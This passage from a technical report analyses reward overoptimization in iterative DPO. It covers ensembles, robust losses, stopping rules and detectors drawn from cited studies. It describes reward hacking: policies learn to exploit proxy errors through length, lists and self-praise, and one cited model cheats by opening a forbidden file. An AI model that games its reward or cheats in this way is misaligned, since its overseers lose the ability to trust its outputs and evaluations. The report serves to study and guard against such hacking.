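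The earlier formula for the rate at which true quality changes makes the condition more exact. Suppose that retraining works perfectly, so that the proxy score r equals the true value v plus the labellers' shared error e. Then

dE[v]/dt = Cov(r, v) = Var(v) + Cov(v, e)

Let v be an answer's true quality and e the shared error in its reward. Quality falls if Cov(v, e) is below −Var(v), which can happen only if e varies more than v among the policy's current answers. This becomes more likely as the policy improves and its answers become similar in quality.

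Wolf and colleagues could not detect this problem in their simulation, because the same gold model labelled the comparisons and judged the results. Tu and colleagues had an independent check when they trained their first scorers. They kept DeepSeek-V3's marks only if these agreed with the known final answer, and discarded any that showed no error in a solution with the wrong result. Most chat prompts have no reference answer for such a check.

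## Reward-model ensembles and losses that distrust uncertain labels

Retraining a reward model requires new labels on the current policy's answers. Developers who can't collect them can still make a frozen reward model safer to optimize against. One option is to use an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. If the models give an answer very different scores, at least one of them is wrong, and a developer can treat that answer with caution even without knowing which model is wrong. The other option is to keep a single reward model and change the DPO loss so that uncertain labels affect the policy less.

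### Three rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning several scores into one:

- **Mean.** The answer gets the average of the members' scores.
- **Minimum.** The answer gets the lowest score that any member gives it.
- **Variance penalty.** The answer gets the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ is a constant that the developer chooses.

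In a constructed example, three reward models score three answers to the same prompt, and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | **4** | 0 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | **2** | 2 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | **2.25** |

Each rule gives a different winner. If models 1 and 2 overrate D, the mean passes their error on to the policy, while the other two rules block it. If model 3 is wrong instead, those two rules reject the best answer.

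The variance penalty can also lower an answer's combined score when one member's score rises, if that score is already more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, which is 1 point in the example. If model 3 gave E a score of 8 instead of 5, E's mean would rise to 4 but its penalised score would fall from 2 to 0. The penalty's size relative to the mean also depends on the units, because doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids this scaling problem.

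As with the minimum over successive reward models, the two cautious rules work only if all the members share a zero point. Suppose model 3 scored every answer 10 points higher. Its own ranking and the ranking by mean would stay the same, but both cautious rules would choose D. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fixed this during training by adding a small penalty on (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))², which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. Iterative DPO allows a simpler fix because every prompt has several answers, so a developer can subtract each model's average score for that prompt before combining the scores.

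### From ensemble scores to DPO pairs

The simplest way to use an ensemble in iterative DPO is to rank the answers by their combined score. The ordinary DPO loss ignores the size of the score gap, so a penalty has no effect until it changes which answer comes first or last, but then the effect is large. In the example, the mean produces the pair "D beats F", the minimum produces "E beats D" and the variance penalty produces "F beats D". Under both cautious rules, D is rejected despite having the highest mean, and training pushes the policy away from it.

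A developer who only wants to avoid learning from doubtful labels can drop every pair on which the ensemble members disagree. In the example, models 1 and 2 rank the answers D, F, E and model 3 ranks them E, F, D, so no pair would be kept. This filter works well if the members make independent mistakes. If three such models each ranked 70% of pairs correctly, all three would agree on 37% of the pairs, and 93% of those labels would be right. Mistakes that all the members share would pass the filter, just as mistakes shared by labellers survive a majority vote.

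Dropping pairs is also risky, because an answer that appears in no pair can still become more likely. Making the doubtful answer the rejected one prevents this, but that answer may be a good one.

A compromise is to soften the label, replacing the all-or-nothing value with the ensemble's average probability that the first answer wins. Each member's probability comes from applying the Bradley-Terry model to the gap between its scores for the two answers. The resulting loss equals the expected loss from labeling the first answer as the winner and then flipping that label at random, with a flip probability equal to the average probability that the first answer loses.

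For D against F, the three gaps are 3, 3 and −1.5, which give probabilities of 95%, 95% and 18%. Their average is 70%, so the loss is lowest when the gap z between the implicit rewards is 0.83. With an ordinary label, the loss would keep falling as z grew. Softening the labels therefore also reduces part of the harm from one-sided labels, even on pairs where the members agree.

### Five small reward models against one

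Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in the kind of simulation Gao and colleagues introduced. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The team trained five proxy reward models on the same labels, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. In the main experiments, each proxy had 44 million parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion. Because human annotators often disagree, the team also ran every test with 25% of the proxies' training labels flipped.

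When selecting the best of up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles reached a final gold score about 30% higher than a single proxy's with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones. Scoring answers by the ensemble's minimum or with a variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but scoring them by the mean did when labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it without visibly reducing quality. A single proxy reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

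The team also measured how much the five proxies disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels and the mean rule, the variance of their scores grew by a factor of about 2.5, so the policy was moving towards answers that some proxies overrated. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble made a noticeable difference, but adding a fifth helped little. The ensembles also helped when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

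These proxies stayed frozen while the policy trained, like the reward model in this report's iterative DPO loop. Coste and colleagues left open whether an ensemble would help as much if developers also retrained it on fresh data.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning.

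The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on the Reddit summarization task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, and they overrated the same answers.

Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs therefore worked better. With the largest reward models and the mean rule, best-of-n selection produced summaries that beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 85.3% for the average single model. The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of members, and the mean was usually the best rule or close to it.

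In reinforcement learning, which moved the policy much further, quality fell most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs. More of the fall showed up when the judge was PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not trained on the preference data, than when it was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences. This is another reason to choose a judge unconnected to the scorer.

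Even the best ensembles failed to prevent some flaws, because every member rewarded them. An assistant trained for helpfulness came to write about 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers.

Some simple algebra shows why disagreement can miss such errors. Suppose that each of k scores contains an error with variance s², and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The error in the mean score then has variance

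s²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

while the expected variance between the members' scores is s²·(1 − ρ)·(k − 1)/k. With five independent members, the error that remains in the mean is 0.2s² and the disagreement is 0.8s², so the disagreement is a generous warning. With a correlation of 0.8, the remaining error is 0.84s² and the disagreement is only 0.16s². The ensemble is then less accurate and also appears more certain. A length bonus that all members share adds nothing to the disagreement, so it would compound over the rounds just as it does with one reward model.

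Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles measure uncertainty reasonably well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, therefore look for unfamiliar answers directly. Their scorer also predicts which tokens could come next in the reward model's training data. They count an answer as unfamiliar if it contains any token that the data would not support. When they compared answers from a reinforcement learning run with the starting model's answers, the proxy agreed with the gold standard on 75.9% of pairs with familiar answers and 58.1% of pairs with unfamiliar ones.

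The method trains the policy to avoid unsupported tokens without changing the value of other tokens. A developer using DPO could use the same test to avoid choosing unfamiliar answers as winners. But the test is biased against long answers, because a single unsupported token is enough to flag one. If one token in a thousand were unsupported at random, the test would flag 18% of 200-token answers and 55% of 800-token answers. Length may also explain some of the difference in accuracy.

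Neither ensemble experiment used DPO. Choosing the best of K answers in iterative DPO is the same operation as best-of-n selection, so the best-of-n results apply quite directly to the first round. However, recipes usually sample four to ten answers, and Eisenstein and colleagues saw the largest benefits at higher values of n. The mixed results from reinforcement learning are probably the better guide to later rounds, because the policy has changed by then. Any claim that an ensemble would delay the decline over several full rounds of DPO is an inference from these other settings.

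### Cheaper ensembles and averaged weights

Five reward models take five times as much compute to train and run as one. In iterative DPO, the extra compute for running them is tolerable because a reward model processes a finished answer in one forward pass, while the policy needs a pass for every token it generates. Memory and training compute are larger obstacles to using an ensemble.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by giving one network three output layers that each produce a score. In a PPO test with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the shared network reached gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models. It also needed only one pass through the training data, compared with three for each separate model. The three scorers share almost all their weights, so they probably share most of their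 errors too. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensemble members with their own LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in the output layer.

In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed WARM (weight-averaged reward models), another approach, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into a single network. For deep networks, the result's scores only approximate the average of the original models' scores, though the two would be equal if the models were linear. Running the averaged model takes no more compute than running one of the originals. According to *UMM-RM*, averaging makes scores more reliable on answers unlike the training data.

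Weight averaging produces a single network that gives one score, so the developer can no longer take the minimum of several scores, measure disagreement or drop disputed pairs. It also normally requires members that started from the same pretrained model, since the weights of separately pretrained networks don't correspond to one another. That rules out the diversity from separate pretraining, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

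### Training on score gaps instead of labels

A reward model's scores contain more information than its rankings, and ordinary DPO discards it. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train the policy so that its implicit reward gap matches the reward model's score gap. With s(y) again standing for log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the loss is

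L = E[(β·s(y₁) − β·s(y₂) − (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))²]

The target change in the policy is now almost zero for a score gap of 0.01 and large for a gap of 5. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs are diverse enough, this loss has the same optimal policy as the standard objective of reward minus a KL penalty.

With a fixed reference model, this would restore the fixed target that one-sided labels remove, so the policy in the three-answer example would stay where it was after round 1 instead of converging on the overrated answer C. The new loss doesn't correct C's score, though, and the policy would still drift if the developer replaced the reference model each round. In iterative DPO, the loss adds almost no computation because the developer has already computed the scores to rank the answers.

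To allow for errors in the scores, Fisch and colleagues also train against a family of reward models that all fit the preference data reasonably well. They look for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement across the family, and show that this amounts to adding one more KL term to the loss.

Judging the policy as a whole is less cautious than taking the minimum score of each answer. Suppose one reward model scores answer G at 4 and H at 0, and another scores G at 0 and H at 4. Each answer has a minimum of 0, so a third answer that both models score at 1 would rank higher under the minimum rule. But a policy that gives G and H equally often averages 2 under both models, so judging the whole policy leaves a reason to keep several kinds of answer.

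The method performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on deliberately biased data, especially with the family of reward models. These were offline experiments on fixed pairs. In a loop with a frozen scorer, the scorer may be the source of the bias. A family of reward models trained on the same comparisons then helps only if at least one member is free of that bias.

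### POWER-DL and labels that fade

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) keep a single ranker but change both the loss and the labels, because rare answers get unreliable labels. They construct a problem with three possible answers, where a bad answer appears in one of N comparisons on average. It has at least a 10% chance of appearing exactly once and winning by luck. DPO then gives the bad answer so much weight that the policy's average reward is at least 0.15 below the best achievable, on a scale from 0 to 1. This holds for any DPO beta and any number of comparisons. If a rare but good answer loses by chance, DPO can also make a strong starting model worse.

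Their loss, POWER, comes from a cautious objective. It looks for the policy with the highest reward when the reward is the least favourable one that still fits the preferences. An entropy term, which favours variety, makes the problem solvable in one step. The practical version maximises the average over pairs of

log σ(β·[log π(y_w|x)/|y_w| − log π(y_l|x)/|y_l| + 1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|]) + η·β·log π(y_w|x)/|y_w|

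This expression has no reference model, and its β weights the entropy term, unlike the usual DPO beta. The part inside σ compares the two answers' average log-probability per token, as SimPO does. The margin 1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l| is tiny for ordinary answers, for example 0.005 when the winner has 100 tokens and the loser has 200. The last term keeps winners probable, which counters the tendency of probability to move to answers outside the data.

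In the constructed problem, η only has to exceed about 4.7/N to prevent the failure. Rashidinejad and Tian used values of 0.0005 and 0.001. At 0.0005, the last term pushes on a winner about 1,000 times more weakly than the preference term does at the start of training. It starts to matter only for pairs that the policy has already learned to separate.

POWER does not protect a good answer that loses by chance, so the full method, POWER-DL, adds dynamic labels. Every pair starts with a label l of 1, meaning full trust in the recorded winner. The loss is l times the loss for the pair as recorded plus 1 − l times the loss with the two answers swapped. After each step, the label moves towards the policy's current probability that the winner is better:

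l ← (1 − γ)·l + γ·σ(d)

Here d is the policy's current gap between the two answers and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast trust fades. (The paper's pseudocode starts the label at 0, which would reverse every pair, but its equations and proof start at 1.)

Training raises σ(d) towards the label l, while the update lowers l towards σ(d). The pair no longer has any effect once l and σ(d) meet, and where they meet depends on their relative speeds. In a simplified policy that starts with no preference, σ(d) begins at 50%. It settles at about 51% if training moves the gap d a tenth as fast as the label fades, at 60% if the speeds are equal, and at 84% if the gap moves ten times as fast. Frequent comparisons therefore have a lasting effect because they move the gap quickly, while rare ones barely change the policy.

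In language-model training, almost every pair occurs only once, so a label gains support mainly from similar pairs that push the policy in the same direction. Relying on this support, like Luo and colleagues' weighting of pairs, defends well against isolated errors but poorly against a frozen reward model's repeated mistakes. Rashidinejad and Tian's theory covers chance errors in a limited dataset, and they leave the interaction with a misspecified reward for future work.

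### Three rounds of DPO, XPO, SimPO and POWER-DL

Rashidinejad and Tian also ran their method in rounds, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and dividing the UltraFeedback prompts into three parts, one for each round. In the one-round setup that this test extends, the policy generates five answers per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. The ranker was probably Armo, an open reward model that the paper names for a parallel setup. The description doesn't mention retraining the ranker.

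The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard. The starting model scored 33.41 and 23.0. XPO (exploratory preference optimization) adds a term to the DPO loss that encourages exploration.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Arena-Hard, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.02 | 42.15 | 42.38 | 31.6 | 37.8 | 38.8 |
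| XPO | 40.96 | 41.33 | 42.42 | 32.6 | 36.3 | 35.7 |
| SimPO | 38.91 | 41.15 | 41.97 | 28.7 | 28.9 | 32.6 |
| POWER-DL | 41.42 | 43.48 | 46.55 | 34.4 | 39.8 | 42.1 |

Plain DPO's scores leveled off but did not decline. Its AlpacaEval gains were 6.6, 2.1 and 0.2 points, and its Arena-Hard score still rose slightly in the last round. This run therefore shows no overoptimization for POWER-DL to correct. The plateau is not inevitable, since Shi and colleagues used the same starting model and prompt collection with a frozen reward model, and their run still gained 3.8 points in its third round.

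POWER-DL led DPO on length-adjusted AlpacaEval by 1.4 points after the first round, 1.3 after the second and 4.2 after the third. Most of that advantage comes from one round of one run. On Arena-Hard the final lead was 3.3 points, which is not much larger than the sampling error for 500 questions. POWER-DL's raw AlpacaEval win rate was slightly below DPO's in the first two rounds, so its early lead depended on the length adjustment. In the third round its raw win rate was also higher, at 43.2% to DPO's 40.8%.

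The one-round experiments on all the prompts help separate the effects of the method's two parts. DPO scored 44.20 on AlpacaEval and 38.4 on Arena-Hard. POWER without dynamic labels scored 46.93 and 38.0, and adding dynamic labels raised these scores to 48.97 and 41.5. The whole gain over DPO on Arena-Hard therefore came from the dynamic labels. cDPO, which softens every label by the same amount, scored 44.96 and 39.5.

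The same figures are discouraging for using several rounds in this setup. One round on all the prompts gave a higher length-controlled win rate than three rounds on a third of the prompts each, by 1.8 points for DPO and 2.4 points for POWER-DL. On Arena-Hard, three rounds did better by about half a point.

Rashidinejad and Tian present their results on mathematics and other tasks as further evidence against reward hacking. After one round, POWER-DL scored 76.2 on GSM8K, compared with 75.3 for the starting model, so it avoided the loss of mathematical accuracy seen in other chat training. The comparison with DPO is less reliable because all nine DPO figures in this setup are identical to those for a different method in the parallel setup, which suggests a copying error.

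The three-round table has no proxy scores, so it can't show whether POWER-DL kept the ranker's scores closer to true quality or just trained a better policy. Scoring each round's answers with both the original ranker and an unrelated judge would distinguish these explanations. Adding ensemble rankings as another condition would also show whether several reward models and a cautious loss are worth combining.

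## Deciding when to stop

Ensembles and cautious losses may delay a fall in quality, but a developer still has to notice it. Iterative DPO involves two stopping decisions. The developer decides how long to train on one set of pairs within a round and, after the round, whether to sample new answers and rank them again with the frozen reward model.

A fall in quality within a round may only mean that the pairs are stale, so they no longer resemble what the policy generates. In the offline runs of Rafailov and colleagues, most policies trained with a small DPO beta peaked in the first quarter of the data. A developer can go back to the round's best checkpoint and sample fresh pairs from it. If quality then falls from the start of the next round, stale pairs can't be the reason, and wrong labels are more likely. The frozen reward model would repeat those errors in further rounds, so this is the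 time to end the loop or retrain the reward model.

### Metrics that keep improving past the peak

The frozen reward model's average score is the easiest number to watch, but it can't reveal the peak. In the idealised policy from the earlier sections, average true value changes at the rate Cov(r, v), where r is the proxy score and v the true value. Putting r in place of v gives the rate for the proxy score itself:

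dE[r]/dt = Cov(r, r) = Var(r)

In idealized training, the average proxy score rises at a rate that depends on the variance of the scores among the policy's answers to each prompt. Variance is never negative, so the average rises until all the answers to a prompt have the same score, even if their quality falls. A slower rise means the scores have become more alike, but it doesn't show whether the answers are good. Real training can depart from this ideal, and the proxy score did fall in Fu and Xue's run with 10% flipped labels. A falling proxy score is a good reason to stop training, but an increase doesn't justify continuing.

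DPO's training metrics are also poor guides to when to stop. Rafailov and colleagues compared the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy with each policy's win rate as judged by GPT-4. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no relation to win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among policies of the same size, neither accuracy nor loss predicted which had the higher win rate. This differs from pretraining and instruction tuning, where a lower loss usually goes with a better model. Loss and accuracy are computed from the two answers in each preference pair, but the win rate is based on what the policy writes, which may resemble neither answer.

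### Correcting the proxy score for length

Lanchantin and colleagues chose their chat checkpoints by length-normalised proxy score on about 470 held-out prompts, using the same Athene reward model that had ranked the training pairs. They preferred this to retraining the reward model or adding a length penalty to the loss because it was simpler, and they report that it generalised well.

Subtracting a fixed penalty per token is a safer way to normalise scores for length than dividing by the number of tokens, because a Bradley-Terry reward model has no natural zero. Suppose one answer scores 4 points with 400 tokens and another scores 5 points with 600 tokens. Dividing gives 0.010 and 0.008 points per token, so the shorter answer ranks higher. Subtracting 10 from every score doesn't change the reward model's rankings, but the results per token become −0.015 and −0.008, so the longer answer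 now ranks higher.

Normalising the reward score for length doesn't correct the reward model's other errors. The chat checkpoint that Lanchantin and colleagues selected solved far fewer mathematics problems than the starting model. When they combined chat and mathematics training, they selected checkpoints by averaging the length-normalised score with accuracy on held-out mathematics problems. Yet the policy trained on mathematics and then on chat lost its gains in mathematics. Perhaps no checkpoint had kept its mathematical skill, or the reward score outweighed accuracy in the average. A developer can prevent the latter by setting a minimum accuracy, for example by rejecting any checkpoint that loses more than 3 points.

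### Scorers kept out of training

A second reward model that never ranks training pairs is a better monitor, because training doesn't directly push the policy towards the monitor's errors. It still has to give bad answers low enough scores. In the three-answer example, suppose a monitor ranks all three answers correctly but gives C −0.5 instead of its true value of −3. The monitor's average score is 0.39 at the start, then 0.59, 0.65 and 0.47 after rounds 1, 2 and 3. The average peaks after round 2, one round too late. If the monitor scored C as the first model does, its average would never peak. The results on ensembles suggest choosing a monitor with different pretraining, and preferably different preference data.

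Singhal and colleagues picked one of their D2PO checkpoints by the score of a reward model that they kept updating with gold labels. They call this score an effective stopping criterion because it correlated well with the true reward, but they do not show the data. An advantage of updating the model is that its training includes recent answers. However, D2PO also uses the model to rank the training pairs, so the policy can learn to exploit it.

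Each update to the reward model can also shift its zero point and scale, so a score of 2.1 from the new version may not indicate a better answer than a 1.8 from the old one. To compare checkpoints fairly, a developer should save each checkpoint's answers and score them all with the newest version of the reward model.

A growing gap between the training score and a monitor's score can warn of reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea by building a known flaw into the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using a language model as the judge, and added half a point to the score of any answer with a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They dated the onset of hacking to the first step by which the gap between the scores with and without the bonus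 had passed a threshold and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

Hacking occurred in six of the eight combinations of task and feature, with onsets from step 68 to step 478, so a fixed number of steps is a poor stopping rule. The policy tended to find a feature sooner if that feature had accompanied good answers early in training. If this holds more widely, developers should watch length closely, since long answers are often informative.

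The same experiment shows that a developer who relies only on a general chat benchmark can end up keeping the worse model. After training on instruction-following data, the model that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the bonus. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, with 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewarded some of the same habits.

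### A limit on distance

A developer can measure the policy's KL divergence from the starting model without labels, by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the difference between each answer's log-probabilities under the two models. A pilot run with gold comparisons can locate the KL divergence at which answer quality peaks, and later runs with the same reward model and training recipe can stop near that value.

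The estimate of the peak can be rough, because quality changes slowly around it. The table shows what share of the best possible gain is kept if training stops too early or too late, under each of the two formulas that fitted the DPO results of Rafailov and colleagues about equally well.

| KL divergence at the stop, relative to the peak | Reinforcement learning formula | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
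| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| One half | 95% | 91% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

Under both formulas, stopping at half the optimal distance loses less true reward than stopping at double. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early.

The developer has to measure the current policy's distance from the original policy, not from each round's reference model. A distance limit from one run doesn't carry over to a new reward model, whose peak may be at a different distance.

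### Detectors that use internal representations

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual answers inside the reward model. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a vector s, and its training penalises information that doesn't help to predict preferences. They compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these vectors for the starting model's answers. The distance of a new answer from this cluster is then

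D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the starting answers vary little. If the starting vectors follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution. This gives a cutoff that starting answers would exceed only, for example, 1% of the time, and any answer beyond it counts as an outlier. The detector reports the share of outliers, which should be about 1% before training.

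In PPO runs with four language models, the share of outlier answers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Most of the outliers were answers that GPT-4 had marked as reward hacking because they were overcautious, off the point, or wordy and repetitive. Miao and colleagues propose using this share as a signal for early stopping.

The method does not work with an ordinary frozen reward model, because the outliers did not reliably match the hacked answers. A developer would also have to train an InfoRM model, though it could be used only for monitoring. The detector measures how unusual an answer is rather than how bad, so it could flag a real improvement in style or miss a false claim in a familiar style. When Miao and colleagues trained the policy with InfoRM, quality on harmlessness prompts still declined somewhat toward the end of training, although the share of outliers stayed low.

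Researchers can also monitor the policy with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examines a model that plays a number game and can cheat by opening a forbidden file. It reports that a probe can become less reliable as training changes the model, but that refitting the probe restored its performance to 0.97–0.98 at every checkpoint. Refitting requires labelled examples of cheating, however, and it is much easier to label the opening of a file than a chat answer that the reward model has overrated.

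### How many gold comparisons a small fall requires

A developer can avoid these indirect signals by having people or a strong judge compare fresh answers with a baseline's. The difficulty is that small changes require a great many comparisons. In Fu and Xue's run with 10% flipped labels, the win rate fell from 61.5% to 59.7% in the third round. The number of independent judgements needed at each checkpoint to detect such a fall is

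n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. The result is about 11,600 judgements per checkpoint. Judging both checkpoints would cost about $2,800 at 12 cents per GPT-4 label, the price Singhal and colleagues paid in 2024.

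Using the same prompts at both checkpoints reduces the number of prompts needed. Some prompts are easy for both policies and some are hard for both, and comparing results prompt by prompt cancels out this shared variation. Only prompts on which the verdict changes provide evidence of a difference. If the verdict changes on a share c of the prompts, the developer needs about 7.85·c/(p₁ − p₂)² prompts.

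| Prompts with a changed verdict | Prompts needed | Cost of judging both checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 48% (verdicts unrelated) | 11,600 | $2,800 |
| 30% | 7,300 | $1,700 |
| 20% | 4,800 | $1,200 |
| 10% | 2,400 | $580 |

A developer can also have the judge compare the two checkpoints' answers directly, without a baseline. Under the Bradley-Terry model, win rates of 61.5% and 59.7% against the same opponent imply that the better policy beats the other 51.9% of the time. Distinguishing that rate from 50% takes about 5,500 judgements in total, or $660. The estimate assumes preferences are consistent across opponents, which they may not be.

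Fu and Xue tested on 1,000 prompts. Even if only 20% of the verdicts changed, a test of that size would detect a real fall of 1.8 points only about a quarter of the time. The measured win rate would also drop in about a quarter of such tests if the third round had really added 1 point, and in about half if quality had stayed the same. So when a paper runs three rounds and reports four benchmarks, some of them will probably drop in the last round even if quality has only levelled off. Larger falls on two other measures make the decline Fu and Xue report more believable.

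### Waiting for two falls in a row

To avoid stopping a run because of a single bad score, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose in *EvalStop* waiting for two successive falls in an outside quality score, then stopping and keeping the best earlier checkpoint. They tested the rule on simulated training runs, some of which overoptimized while others improved to the end. Of the runs it stopped, 98% were overoptimizing, and it caught 99% of all overoptimizing runs. A rule that waited for the training loss to level off caught only 38%, because the loss levelled off at about the same time in good and bad runs.

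These figures are probably too optimistic for iterative DPO. The simulated falls were large, between 0.10 and 0.30, and none of the simulated DPO runs overoptimized. When Zhang and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise to 0.12, the share of correct stops dropped to 81% and the rule missed 30% of the bad runs. If the underlying score is flat and the noise is independent, six successive scores contain two falls in a row about half the time. Stopping on a plateau does little harm, but the same noise can also trigger a stop in a run that is still slowly improving.

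The rule also needs frequent checks. In the simulation, checking after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1%. In a three-round DPO run with one check per round, if the policy peaked in round 2, the run would end before a second fall could occur. The rule is more useful when applied to checkpoints within a round.

### A stopping procedure

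The following procedure uses cheap signals to decide when gold comparisons are worth their cost.

1. Before training, choose the judge, the prompts and the threshold for stopping. With 1,000 shared prompts and 20% of verdicts changing, sampling error alone can produce a difference of 2.8 points, so a threshold below 3 points would cause many false alarms.
2. Set aside two groups of prompts that play no part in training, one for choosing a checkpoint and one for the final test. Include some tasks with checkable answers.
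3. Save several checkpoints in every round, together with their answers to the first group of prompts.
4. At each checkpoint, record the KL divergence from the original policy, the average answer length and the score from a separate reward model.
5. Collect gold comparisons at the end of every round, and sooner if one of these signals changes sharply. Compare the current policy with the best one so far on the same prompts.
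6. If quality falls by more than the threshold within a round, return to the best checkpoint and sample fresh pairs. If it falls again in the next round, end the loop.
7. Keep the best checkpoint, which may come from an early round. If the comparisons can't separate two checkpoints, take the one closer to the original policy.
8. Test the chosen checkpoint once on the second group of prompts, preferably with a different judge, and report that result.

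The last step matters because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, a bias that fresh prompts remove. If ten checkpoints were equally good and the developer judged each on a separate set of 1,000 prompts, the highest measured win rate would exceed the true one by about 2.4 points on average.

Stopping limits the damage but doesn't correct the reward model. In the three-answer example, the best stopping point is after round 1. By then, the bad answer C is already more common than at the start, and the policy is worse than it would have been after one round with a correct reward model. If training resumes from that checkpoint with the same reward model, C will become even more common.
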